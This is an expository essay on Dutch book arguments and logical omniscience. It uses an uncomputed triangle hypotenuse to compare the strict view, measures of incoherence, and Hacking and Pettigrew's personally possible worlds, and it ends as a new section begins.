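# Dutch books against agents who have not finished a computation

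## Sure-loss bets and a triangle whose third side has not been worked out

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept one by one at their own odds, but that together lose them money however things turn out. Philosophers and statisticians have used the idea since the 1920s to argue that degrees of belief ought to follow the rules of probability. They argue that if your beliefs break these rules, someone can sell you bets that together must lose, and that something is wrong with beliefs that would let you buy them.

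The argument works well enough for horse races and the weather, but it has trouble with mathematics. The two shorter sides of a right triangle determine the longest, since by Pythagoras's theorem its square equals the sum of their squares. Someone who knows the two shorter sides may still not have calculated the third. Until they do, they are unsure of a length that could not have been otherwise, and a person who has done the calculation can offer them bets that are certain to lose. Does that make them irrational, or only less informed than the person offering the bets? Writers on probability have known about such cases since at least 1950, and the question has come up again in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what rational agents are and how they could reason.

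### Credences as betting prices

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The usual way to give this number a meaning beyond a feeling of conviction is through bets. Suppose a bet pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. To someone whose credence in rain is 0.8, the bet is worth on average 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $0 = $0.80. They should be willing to buy it for $0.80 or less and sell it for $0.80 or more. We can therefore measure a person's credence as the price, in dollars, at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet.

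The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* likens the procedure to weighing. We say an iron bar weighs two kilograms because it balances against two copies of a standard weight, not because that number is inside the bar. The offered bet corresponds to the scales, and the fixed prize to the standard weight.

Someone who sells a bet takes the price now and owes the $1 later if the claim proves true. Selling a bet on rain for $0.80 has the same result as buying a bet on no rain for $0.20. Either way, the person gains $0.80 if it stays dry and loses $0.20 if it rains. Naming a price therefore doesn't settle whether a person should buy or sell, and the argument lets the other party, the bookie, choose.

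This is too crude as a definition of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He may happily stake $2 on either of two bets but refuse to take both, because he would then have no bus fare, even though his credences have not changed. And a person who is confident of buying no bets today should not pay $0.95 for a bet on that claim, because the purchase makes it false. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* handles such cases by imagining a second agent with the same beliefs that cares only about money and values each dollar as much as the last. If the beliefs are rational for one agent, they should be rational for the other. The agent in the examples below is of this simple kind. These objections matter a good deal to anyone who wants to prove that all rational people have probabilistic credences, but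 they do not help with the triangle, which is still a puzzle for an agent that cares only about money.

### The Dutch book theorem

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Frank Ramsey wrote, almost in passing, that a person whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could have a book made against them and "would stand to lose in any event". In 1937, Bruno de Finetti took degrees of belief to be betting prices and called them coherent when no such book is possible.

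The Dutch book theorem concerns three laws of credence. No credence is below 0. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", has credence 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences. The theorem is that if a set of prices breaks any of these laws, there is a set of bets at those prices on which one side is certain to lose.

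For each law, the proof shows how to construct bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who violates it. Someone who prices a claim at minus $0.20 would pay a buyer $0.20 to take the bet, and would owe another $1 if the claim came true. Someone who prices a tautology at $0.90 will sell a bet on it for $0.90 and then have to pay out $1. The addition law takes three bets. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a person has credence 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 in "A or B", where A and B cannot both be true. They will buy bets on A and on B for a total of £0.60, and sell a bet on "A or B" for £0.50. The two bets they bought pay £1 between them if either claim is true, which is what they owe on the bet they sold, so they lose £0.10 whatever happens.

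An agent knows that a triangle has a right angle and that the two sides meeting there, the legs, measure 696 and 697. It also knows from a reliable source that the third side measures 984, 985 or 986, but it has not worked out which. The answer is 985, because 696² + 697² = 484,416 + 485,809 = 970,225 = 985². There is also a shortcut. The squares of the legs end in 6 and 9, so their sum ends in 5, and 985 is the only candidate whose square ends in 5. The numbers are small to keep the arithmetic easy to check, but legs of forty digits could be used for a harder example.

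Suppose the agent prices the bets on 984, 985 and 986 at $0.40, $0.40 and $0.30. A bookie sells it all three for $1.10. Exactly one bet pays $1, so the agent loses $0.10 whichever length is right. The bookie only has to add up the prices and know, as the agent does, that exactly one of the three lengths is right; it doesn't have to do any geometry. We can call this a price-only book, because anyone can find it from the agent's prices and the logical relations that the agent already recognises. The agent also faces a sure loss if it will sell the bets at prices that add up to less than $1. If it asks $0.30 for each, the bookie buys all three for $0.90 and collects $1.

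The recipe fails for prices of $0.30, $0.40 and $0.30, which add up to exactly $1. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to an agent whose prices obey the laws of probability. For the triangle, the proof is short. Suppose the bookie sells the agent *a* bets on 984, *b* bets on 985 and *c* bets on 986, where a negative number means that the bookie buys. The agent pays 0.3*a* + 0.4*b* + 0.3*c* whatever the length, and gets back *a* if the side is 984, *b* if it is 985 and *c* if it is 986. The average of these three payouts, weighted by the agent's own credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, is also 0.3*a* + 0.4*b* + 0.3*c*, so the weighted average of the agent's net results is zero. The three net results therefore cannot all be negative, and in at least one case the agent does not lose.

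"In every case" means in every world of a given set, where a world is a complete assignment of true or false to the claims on which the agent has credences. Credences are coherent over a set of worlds if no Dutch book loses in every world of that set. The example so far has three worlds, one for each length, and the prices 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 are coherent over them. The difficulty is whether three is the right number of worlds.

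### From a sure loss to a charge of irrationality

The theorem is purely mathematical, so drawing a conclusion about rationality from it takes a further argument. The common version starts from the premise that an agent should find any bet at its own credences acceptable. By the theorem, a bettor could then make a certain profit from an agent whose credences break the laws of probability. The argument counts being open to this as a fault and concludes that the agent ought to obey the laws.

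The Dutch book argument is weak as a warning about money. An incoherent agent may never meet a bookie, and can decline to bet if it does. The same prices can also guarantee it a profit. The agent with prices of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 would sell all three bets for $1.10 and pay out only $1, a certain gain of $0.10. The philosopher Alan Hájek uses this symmetry to construct what he calls the Czech book argument, which concludes that one ought to break the laws of probability. He avoids that conclusion by assuming that agents accept bets that are better than fair as well as bets that are exactly fair. A coherent agent will then also take a sure profit if someone offers one, such as all three triangle bets for $0.90. Sure gains are therefore not special to incoherent agents, though sure losses still are.

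Even so, it is odd to judge beliefs by how a swindler could exploit them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines someone who gives money to people with incoherent beliefs. He would make incoherence profitable, but nobody would conclude that it was reasonable. It is unclear, then, why the possibility of losing money to a swindler should show that incoherence is unreasonable.

A popular answer, going back to Ramsey, is that the lost money is only a symptom. Ramsey objected that an incoherent person's choices would depend on the exact form in which the options were offered. The price-only book is an example. One bet on each of the three lengths, held together, is worth exactly a dollar, and the agent is in a position to see this. Yet it would pay $1 for a plain dollar and $1.10 for the same dollar split into three bets. In 1993, Brad Armendt described this flaw as a divided mind, because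 the agent puts two values on one thing. That is a defect even if no bookie exploits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can deduce the unfairness of the bets from the agent's own beliefs and values, which distinguishes this loss from one inflicted by a bookie who knows more about the facts.

That is a good reason to criticize the prices 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, but it does not automatically apply to every violation of the laws of probability. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a person who is less than fully confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because they have not heard about the proof. Their credence is too low on a strict reading of the laws, but it is hard to find anything they have priced twice.

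### Certainty about all of mathematics

How strict the laws are depends on which truths the second law assigns credence 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three versions of that law. The weakest covers just tautologies, meaning truths that depend only on the words "and", "or", "not" and "if". A stronger version covers all truths of logic, and the strongest covers all necessary truths, including those of mathematics.

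The weaker versions don't protect an agent from every sure loss. "Nothing is both red and green all over" is not a truth of logic, so an agent can price a $1 bet on it at $0.90 without violating either of them. The agent will still lose $0.10, for certain, to anyone who buys the bet. Preventing such losses takes the strongest version, which also requires what philosophers call logical omniscience, or certainty of every logical and mathematical truth, including the result of every computation. No amount of diligence would fully meet this requirement, because there is no general procedure for deciding whether a given sentence is even a truth of logic.

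Whether the agent's credences about the triangle are acceptable depends on the version chosen. If only tautologies must get credence 1, then 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 are acceptable, because the logic of "and", "or" and "not" treats "the third side is 985" as a claim with no inner structure and so doesn't connect it with the lengths of the legs. But a right triangle with legs of 696 and 697 necessarily has a third side of 985. If all necessary truths must get credence 1, an agent who is certain of the legs must therefore have credences of 0, 1 and 0.

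*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper on how a reasoner could assign probabilities to mathematical claims before it has settled them, gives a short argument that shows how demanding it is to obey the laws of probability. By the addition law, if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). This is because B can be true either with A or without A, and these cases exclude each other, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A), where the last term cannot be negative. Now let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that it is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" cannot hold while B fails, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies B. A reasoner that obeys the laws must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

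The same thing happens with bets on the third side of the triangle. The agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $1 and "the third side is 985" at $0.40. The bookie sells the agent the first bet for $1 and buys the second from it for $0.40. The first bet pays the agent back its $1. The third side is 985, so the agent must pay $1 on the second bet and loses $0.60 overall. Since the first bet has no net effect, the bookie can leave it out and just buy the bet on 985.

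So an agent whose prices add up to exactly $1, and who was safe a moment ago, is bound to lose after all. Here are its results beside those of the agent who bought all three bets for $1.10:

| What the agent does | If the side is 984 | If the side is 985 | If the side is 986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys all three bets, at $0.40, $0.40 and $0.30 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Sells the bet on 985 for $0.40, with its prices at $0.30, $0.40 and $0.30 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |

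The columns for 984 and 986 describe impossible cases. Selling the bet on 985 is a sure loss if those columns are removed, and an ordinary gamble if they are kept. By the agent's own probabilities, the gamble had a 0.6 chance of gaining $0.40 and a 0.4 chance of losing $0.60, for an expected gain of zero, and the agent lost through bad luck.

To profit from prices of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the bookie only had to add them up. With prices of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, only a bookie who knows that the third side is 985 can count on winning. A bookie who has not worked out the side and buys one bet at random from the agent makes $0.60 one time in three and loses $0.30 the other two times, breaking even on average. This can be called an answer-dependent book, because nobody can put it together reliably without finishing the computation.

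The agent can avoid a sure loss only by pricing the bets at 0, 1 and 0, and without doing the sum, it can reach those prices only by a lucky guess. If it guesses 984, it will pay $1 for a worthless bet. Several philosophers, including Kennedy and Chihara, have noticed how strange this makes the advice to avoid sure losses. Suppose that an agent has to price a claim that it knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. If it quotes any price strictly between 0 and 1, it is certain to lose to a bookie who knows which it is, but if it guesses 0 or 1 blindly, it has a chance of escaping the loss. Yet an intermediate credence may be the one that fits the agent's evidence. In the triangle case, an agent that spreads its confidence over three lengths because it has no grounds for picking one seems to be thinking more sensibly than an agent that settles on 985 for no reason.

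The problem is older than the literature on computers that reason. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) considered the claim that the millionth digit of π is 7. By his own axioms, its probability had to be 0 or 1. But nobody had done the calculation, and he thought it natural, "at any rate for betting purposes", to put the probability at about 1/10. He regretted that his theory, like most others, ruled this judgment out.

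Good also suggested amending one of his axioms, which let a reasoner substitute equivalent propositions for one another. The amended axiom allows the substitution only if "you have seen" that they are equivalent. A set of beliefs that leads to a contradiction should then be judged *now* unreasonable. In the triangle example, the agent's credence of 0.4 in 985 is reasonable until the agent squares the two legs and adds the squares. Good thought the amendment had practical importance, because chess players and applied mathematicians save time by relying on theorems that they consider only very likely. One of his examples is the habit of assuming that a sequence has nearly reached its limit because the last three terms are close together. A theory of probability that forbids intermediate credences in mathematics cannot account for this practice.

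### A Dutch book, or a bookie who knows the answer?

Imagine a race between three horses. The agent prices bets that pay $1 on each horse winning at $0.30, $0.40 and $0.30. A bookie who has fixed the race buys the bet on the favourite for $0.40, and the favourite wins. The agent loses $0.60, and this loss was certain from the moment it agreed to the sale. Nobody would call the agent irrational for this, because the bookie had inside information that the agent lacked.

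The standard argument excludes the fixed race by how it defines a guaranteed loss. A loss is guaranteed only if it would occur however the facts had turned out, and the favourite could have lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the same restriction, which counts a loss as sure only if it does not depend on contingent facts. This restriction handles the race correctly, but it makes the triangle bet a genuine Dutch book. The third side could not have measured 984 when the legs measure 696 and 697, so the $0.60 loss is guaranteed.

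The triangle case and the fixed race have the same prices and the same loss, and in both the agent sold a bet to someone who knew how it would come out. This resemblance was central to the informal exchange that brought the triangle into the discussion in agent foundations. The question is whether there is a Dutch book against every agent who has not correctly worked out the third side, or whether a bookie who has worked it out holds insider knowledge, as the race-fixer does, so that the bet proves nothing about the agent's rationality.

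Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of ignorance with a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. Perhaps the output depends on a coin toss we did not see, and we have to look at the coin to find out. Or perhaps the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Then we could find the output by thinking alone, and this is logical uncertainty. The agent at the racetrack was like the person who missed the coin toss. The agent with the triangle had all the information it needed, so critics can fault it for not working out the third side, though that criticism sounds less convincing if the legs have forty digits and the agent has ten seconds to quote its prices.

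"Sure" can also mean foreseeable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent may then put some credence in a necessary falsehood without facing a foreseeable loss, given what is known at the time, and asks whether the agent itself must be able to foresee the loss. This question hardly matters for the price-only book, since agent and bookie can both add three prices and get $1.10. But it determines whether the loss in the answer-dependent book counts as sure, because the bookie foresees the $0.60 loss and the agent doesn't until it finishes the calculation.

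In the informal exchange, one side held that an agent who cannot do the calculation, perhaps because the numbers are too large, can still avoid Dutch books relative to what it currently knows by spreading its credence over the possible lengths. More computation would let it gamble more wisely, but it need not give up probabilities in the meantime. The other side agreed, if "probabilities" just means numbers that represent degrees of belief. But an agent, they argued, may lack the computing power to enforce the full laws of probability, in which case it can at most aim to avoid the Dutch books that are easy to compute, and will remain open to some that are hard. Both sides were inclined to treat logical and empirical ignorance alike, and one proposal was that an agent should learn in the same way from losses due to either.

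None of this settles whether the agent with the triangle was irrational to quote its prices, or was rational and knew less than the buyer. Its prices added up to exactly $1, but it sold the bet on 985 for $0.40 to someone who had calculated the third side, and the sale was certain to lose it $0.60.

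## The case that the agent falls short of ideal rationality

On the strict view, the agent with the triangle was irrational, at least by the standard of a perfect reasoner. Such a reasoner would have worked out the third side, priced the bets at 0, 1 and 0, and kept its $0.60. Defenders of this view claim that perfect rationality requires certainty about mathematics, and that the agent fell short of it. They don't say that anyone should blame the agent, which would be unreasonable if the legs had forty digits.

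### The Asymmetry Thesis

Anyone who holds this view has to explain why the agent in the fixed horse race, who had the same prices and lost the same $0.60, did nothing irrational. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, defends what he calls the Asymmetry Thesis, which says that rationality requires omniscience and infallibility about logic but not about empirical facts.

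The length of a triangle's side is not strictly a matter of logic. Smithies argues only for the case of logic, but he thinks his reasons extend to other a priori truths, which thinking alone can establish. He does not extend them to every necessary truth. Water is necessarily H2O, but people needed experiments to find this out, and nobody was irrational for doubting it beforehand. On the extended view, the worlds that matter for coherence are those that perfect reasoning could not rule out without further observation, so there are three such worlds for the race and one for the triangle.

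In 1993 the philosopher Richard Foley objected that this distinction is arbitrary. If knowing all of logic is an ideal that we can approach, so is knowing all the facts, and nobody thinks that every gap in our factual knowledge makes us less rational. Smithies replies with a thought experiment about a demon that controls how things seem to its victim. A victim fed false sights and sounds will be wrong about nearly everything but may still be reasoning perfectly well. But if the demon makes contradictions seem true, and the victim believes them for that reason, the victim's rationality is damaged.

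Smithies takes a second reply from David Christensen. In his example, Kelly knows that a grizzly cub is close by and that being close to one is dangerous, but she doesn't connect the two facts. Cherry also knows that bear cubs mean danger, but she doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen argues that good thinking removes mistakes like Kelly's. An agent who made no such mistakes would be logically omniscient but could still be ignorant of any number of facts about the world.

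However, Kelly misses one step that almost anyone would take, while an agent with forty-digit legs would have to take many. Christensen's argument gives a good reason to put logical omniscience at the top of the scale of rationality, and it explains why knowing who fixed the race doesn't count on that scale. It gives less reason to call everything below the top irrational.

Carr (2022) answers Foley differently in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, arguing that a rule to believe every truth defeats itself. Suppose a coin has landed heads and you are unsure whether it did. Both of these are truths, but if you become certain of both, the second stops being true. Mathematics doesn't raise this problem, because becoming certain that the third side is 985 does not change its length.

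Smithies also proposes an explanation for the asymmetry. Our justification for empirical beliefs comes from experience, which can mislead us, but he suggests that our justification for believing a logical truth comes from that truth itself. If we extend this to geometry, the agent had conclusive justification for being certain of 985 before it squared anything, and the calculation would only have enabled it to use that justification. Many readers will find this hard to accept, since the agent could not have told its justification for 985 from a justification for 984. Richard Pettigrew has since tried to explain the asymmetry without requiring ordinary agents to be omniscient.

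### Adding one 587 times

An argument from informal discussions of logical uncertainty is meant to show that the agent breaks a rule it accepts. If the argument works, defenders of the strict view do not need to appeal to a perfect reasoner.

An agent might be unsure whether 298 + 587 = 885 and give it a credence of 0.5. The agent is certain that 298 + 1 = 299, and that adding 1 to both sides of a true equation gives another true equation. So it should be certain that 298 + 2 = 300, then that 298 + 3 = 301, and, after 586 such steps, that 298 + 587 = 885. Since its credence in that last equation is only 0.5, its credence must drop somewhere along the way. Perhaps it gives credence 1 to 298 + 100 = 398 but only 0.5 to 298 + 101 = 399, even though it accepts that the second equation follows from the first.

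If the agent has those two credences, a bookie can exploit it without knowing any arithmetic. The bookie sells it a bet on the first equation for $1 and buys from it a bet on the second for $0.50. If both equations are true, the payouts cancel and the agent loses $0.50. It also loses $0.50 if both are false, and it loses more if only the second is true. It would gain only if the first were true and the second false, which the agent itself rules out. This is a price-only book, like the one against the agent whose three prices added up to $1.10.

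The argument needs the agent to be fully certain of every step. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a preprint about language models, restates Ernest Adams's result that the doubt about a conclusion can be as large as the sum of the doubts about the steps leading to it. Someone who is 99.9% sure of each of the 587 steps could therefore have a credence as low as 1 − 0.587 = 0.413 in the total without breaking the rule, so a credence of 0.5 is allowed. The strict theorist can answer that each step is a necessary truth and deserves credence 1, but this again appeals to a perfect reasoner, which the argument was supposed to avoid.

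Another, simpler reply is that the agent may have no credence about the steps in between. Few people have ever considered whether 298 + 342 = 640, and someone who has no opinion on it has not priced it inconsistently with the other steps. There would then be no step at which the agent breaks the rule. A bookie could ask for the missing prices one by one, but an agent who gives them in order, applying the rule each time, is doing the addition. By the end it will be certain of 885 and will no longer sell a bet on it for $0.50.

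So the argument rules out being certain of every step while doubting the sum, but it does not show that an agent who has not yet taken the steps has broken a rule. The same applies to the triangle. If the agent were already certain that 696² = 484,416, that 697² = 485,809, and that these add up to 985², selling a bet on 985 for $0.40 would contradict its other prices, but the agent in the example has no prices for those three claims.

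In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) prove a general version of the argument. Suppose we require an agent to respect every obvious entailment, so that if A obviously entails B, its credence in B is at least as high as its credence in A. Many proofs consist entirely of obvious steps. If the agent's credence never falls from one step to the next, it cannot be lower at the last step than at the first, so the agent must also respect many entailments that are not obvious.

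Elga and Rayo's solution is to give the agent more than one set of credences. They describe two people looking for an English word that ends in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one of them thinks of it. The other has the information for the purpose of writing an essay but not for solving the puzzle. Similarly, an agent might use one set of credences when it has just worked through the additions and another when someone unexpectedly asks it about 885. Each set is coherent by itself. Elga and Rayo intend this as an account of everyday rationality, so someone who holds the strict view can accept it and still say that an ideal agent would have only one set.

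### Betting a house against a nickel

Christensen also gave one of the best-known objections to requiring certainty about logic. He imagines proving a fairly complex theorem and checking the proof several times. He is extremely confident that it is correct, but he would be foolish to bet his house against a nickel on it. If the house is worth $400,000, the bet is worth taking only if the chance of a mistake is below one in eight million, and nobody checks proofs that reliably. But if the theorem is true, logical omniscience requires credence 1, and someone with credence 1 should take the bet.

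Smithies answers that the agent should accept the bet by ideal standards of rationality, which ignore human limitations, but refuse it by ordinary standards, which take those limitations into account. We generally apply the ordinary standards when we praise or criticise someone's thinking in daily life.

He connects the two by ranking the options from an ideal point of view and then striking out those that the person cannot take on the basis of good enough reasoning. Ordinary standards require the best option left. In his example, a squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat. Ideally the player would shake his opponent's hand, but he is so angry that he might hit him with the racquet, so the sensible thing is to leave the court. Similarly, an ideal reasoner would accept Christensen's bet knowing that it would win, but a person can only accept it hoping that the proof contains no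 mistake.

This answer also addresses the complaint that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Smithies points out that people with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse, cannot give up the belief, yet we still call it irrational. He allows that people ought to do only what they can, in the sense of "ought" tied to praise and blame. But he says the word also has a thinner sense, in which a standard applies even to people who cannot meet it, as when we say that a juggler ought to keep the balls in the air.

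The distinction removes the contradiction, but the ideal standard is of little help to someone deciding whether to bet. Elga and Rayo describe a case in which Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds. Moriarty has left the answer on a note nearby. Looking at the note is obviously permissible, but a decision theory that makes Watson certain of all logical truths implies that he already knows the answer, so even the slight effort of looking would be wasted. A defender of the ideal standard needs a second theory to explain why Watson should read the note, or why the agent with the triangle should get out a calculator.

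### Carr and Thorstad on whose limits count

Carr argues that ideal standards are still worth studying alongside ordinary ones, and begins with the word "ought". Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. Given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true under the same library rules, and they differ only in which circumstances we hold fixed. Carr treats rationality the same way, so we can say that the agent ought to be certain of 985 and that, given ten seconds and forty-digit legs, it ought to spread its credence over the candidates.

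Carr then argues that the first kind of judgment is more fundamental, because the second depends on which cognitive limitations we happen to excuse. We excuse people for limited memory and slow calculation, but not for wishful thinking or overrating their own driving. Both kinds of limitation are widespread, and people can reduce both with effort, so neither fact explains why we treat them differently. She concludes that convention or conversational context determines which limitations we excuse. Ideal rationality avoids this problem because it excuses none.

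Carr thinks convention also affects which inferences we accept. She imagines a man who goes directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic to Lagrange's theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares. His inference cannot lead from truth to falsehood, yet most people would call it a lucky guess. Carr's explanation is that people need a small, shared set of inference rules to trust one another's conclusions, and his rule is not in it. An agent that jumped from legs of 696 and 697 straight to a hypotenuse of 985 would likewise be at fault by ordinary standards, even though it would have exactly the credences that ideal rationality requires.

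David Thorstad replied in 2024 with a defence of bounded rationality, on which an agent's limits and the costs of thinking help determine how it ought to reason. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* compares the two positions. Thorstad denies that the line between excuses and failings has to be conventional. He draws it at an agent's cognitive architecture, the features of its mind that stay the same over time. These include the capacity of working memory but not its current contents. Hughes's *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality* also rejects the idea that ordinary standards are mere conventions, and bases them on how reliable a way of thinking is.

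On Thorstad's proposal, the verdict in the triangle case depends on who is calculating. If an agent's multiplication speed is part of its architecture, it is excused when it has only ten seconds and the legs are forty digits long. A faster agent that quoted the same prices from the same information might not be. Thorstad accepts that what is rational varies with ability, though Lopez-Wild observes that ideal epistemologists hope to avoid this sort of variation. But we routinely take a reasoner's abilities into account when we judge their reasoning, and that doesn't make our judgments arbitrary. Carr's argument is stronger when it is unclear whether a limit is part of the agent's architecture, for instance when the agent could have sped up its arithmetic by practising.

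Lopez-Wild proposes a compromise: demand only what some computer program could do in principle, however long it takes. This would drop the demand for certainty about every truth of logic, since no program can decide them all. The agent with the triangle would still fall short, because a program can easily square even forty-digit leg lengths.

### How far from coherent?

If perfect rationality requires omniscience, every human falls short of it. Carr acknowledges the worry that this standard cannot distinguish careful thinkers from conspiracy theorists. One response is to measure how far each agent falls short.

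Dragonevskiy defines incoherence as the largest profit that a bookie can guarantee per unit staked. A $1 bet counts as one unit, whether the bookie buys or sells it, and the bookie may divide the unit among several bets. Dragonevskiy also gives a short proof of the known result that this profit equals the agent's distance from coherence. The distance from the agent's prices to a coherent list of prices is the largest gap between them on any single bet, and the agent's distance from coherence is the distance to the closest such list.

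On the strict view, the only coherent prices for the triangle are 0, 1 and 0. The agent's prices of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 differ from these by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, and its incoherence is the largest gap, 0.6. The bookie can make $0.30 by selling the agent a bet on 984 or 986, or $0.60 by buying the bet on 985. Splitting the unit between bets would average these profits, so the bookie does best by putting it all on 985.

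In 2017 Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argued that the benefits of coherence come in degrees, so an agent can enjoy some of them without being perfectly coherent. One such benefit is accuracy. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by squaring the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and adding up the squares, so lower scores are better. Dragonevskiy extends an earlier proof that moving from incoherent prices to the nearest coherent ones, with distance measured by squared differences, improves this score in every world under consideration.

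Suppose an agent prices the three lengths at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. If we count all three lengths as possible, the nearest coherent prices are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Moving to them lowers the Brier score from 0.57 to 0.54 if the side is 985, and from 0.77 to 0.74 if it is 984 or 986. The agent can make this improvement without knowing the answer. Here is how several sets of prices compare:

| Prices for 984, 985 and 986 | Incoherence, if all three lengths count as possible | Incoherence, if only 985 does | Brier score, given that the side is 985 |
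|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 1, 0, 0 (a wrong guess) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is awkward for the strict view. The agent with prices of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4 has made an elementary mistake, but the column rates it as less incoherent than the agent whose prices add up to $1, because it happens to have a higher price on the right answer. The Brier score ranks the two in the opposite order. Which agent is closer to coherent therefore depends on the measure, and an agent who doesn't know the answer cannot tell how to reduce the 0.6.

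Smithies rejects closeness to the ideal credences as a measure of rationality for a related reason. If you are given a list of 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all so complicated that you can do no better than chance at telling them apart, a credence of 0.5 in each is reasonable. Someone who guessed them all correctly would match the ideal credences, but only by luck. Smithies would rank credences by the quality of the reasoning behind them, which puts the agent with prices of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 above one that guesses 985 blindly. Carr also denies that the second-best state must be the one nearest to the best, but describes Staffel's approach as ranking credences by their distance from the ideal.

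Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, apply a measure of this kind to mathematics, in answer to Leonard Savage's challenge to make the theory account for the resources that thinking uses. They concede that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent, and ask how an agent can reduce this incoherence by reasoning. They had earlier measured a guaranteed loss as a share of the most the agent could lose, but this works badly for a single mathematical claim. An agent who sells the bet on 985 for $0.99 is certain to lose $0.01, which is also the most it could lose, so its rate of loss is 100%. Selling for $0.40 guarantees a loss of $0.60 but gives the same rate. For such cases they divide the loss by the size of the bet instead, which gives 0.01 and 0.6.

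In one example, a statistician knows that π begins 3.14159 but not that the next digit is 2. A square drawn inside a circle with its corners on the edge covers 2/π of the circle's area, so the share of random points in the circle that land in the square is evidence about π. The statistician starts by treating every possible share as equally likely. If 10¹⁶ points are drawn and 0.63661977236 of them land in the square, Bayes's rule, the standard method for updating credences on evidence, makes the statistician more than 99.9% sure that the true share is between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. Any share in that range makes the next digit of π a 2.

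The starting credences were incoherent, because the share is a mathematical constant and the statistician knew enough geometry to identify it as 2/π. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that under fairly mild conditions Bayes's rule still leads, with probability 1, to the correct value as the points accumulate, and that the incoherence shrinks to zero. The method is very inefficient, since it uses ten quadrillion random points to find a digit that any pocket calculator displays. But it does not require the statistician to start out coherent, and it gives an agent who has not finished a computation a better option than guessing.

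## The case for judging the agent by the possibilities it has ruled out

On the strict view, the columns for 984 and 986 in the agent's table of results are irrelevant, because no right triangle with legs of 696 and 697 has a third side of either length. Ian Hacking, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, first published in 1967), proposed instead that we judge an agent by the possibilities open from its own point of view. A sure loss then counts against the agent only if the agent would lose in every case it has not yet ruled out. The agent had not ruled out 984 or 986 when it sold the bet on 985, so losing the bet was no sign of irrationality.

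Savage pointed out that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can obey the laws of probability only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking responded by weakening the laws. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, generalized Hacking's proposal and extended it to cover how agents should change their credences when they work something out.

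### Which worlds count?

One option dominates another if it is better in every world under consideration. Someone who accepts all the bets in a Dutch book has chosen a dominated option, because refusing every bet would have been better in all of those worlds. The argument therefore depends on which worlds are under consideration, and Pettigrew tries several sets of worlds.

If we judged agents only by the actual world, anyone who chose an option that turned out worse than another would be irrational, including everyone who bet on a losing horse. This confuses the best choice with the rational one. Judging agents by every world that could really have existed is still too strict. The activist Stokely Carmichael later called himself Kwame Ture, so there could not have been a world in which Carmichael was a protégé of the organiser Ella Baker and Ture was not. But someone who has never heard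 that they were the same man cannot rule out such a world, and we would not call them irrational for leaving it open.

Smithies would agree so far, since he allows people to doubt that water is H2O until experiments settle the matter. Pettigrew goes further, allowing that you might not have reasoned long enough to rule out a world in which the axioms of arithmetic are true but there are only finitely many primes. In his view, being rational means doing as well as you can with limited resources, judged from your own limited perspective. Your choice is therefore at fault if another option is better in every world you have left open, because you can see that from your own perspective. You have not reasoned badly if only a better-informed observer can see that your choice is dominated.

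Smithies and Pettigrew disagree mainly about whether not having thought something through excuses an agent in the way that not having observed it does. They can agree on every number in the triangle example and still disagree about this.

Pettigrew calls a world personally possible for someone at a given time if they have not ruled it out by then through experience, reasoning, insight or any other mental activity. If you know that only one team can win the 2019 Rugby World Cup, and you hear from a reliable source that South Africa won it, you rule out the worlds in which England won. If you work through a truth table and find that a formula is always true, you rule out the worlds in which it is false. Hacking came to identify the personally possible worlds with those compatible with everything the person knows. Pettigrew instead defines them by what the person has ruled out, because some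 philosophers doubt that people have all-or-nothing states such as knowledge and belief in addition to their credences.

### The prices that each set of worlds allows

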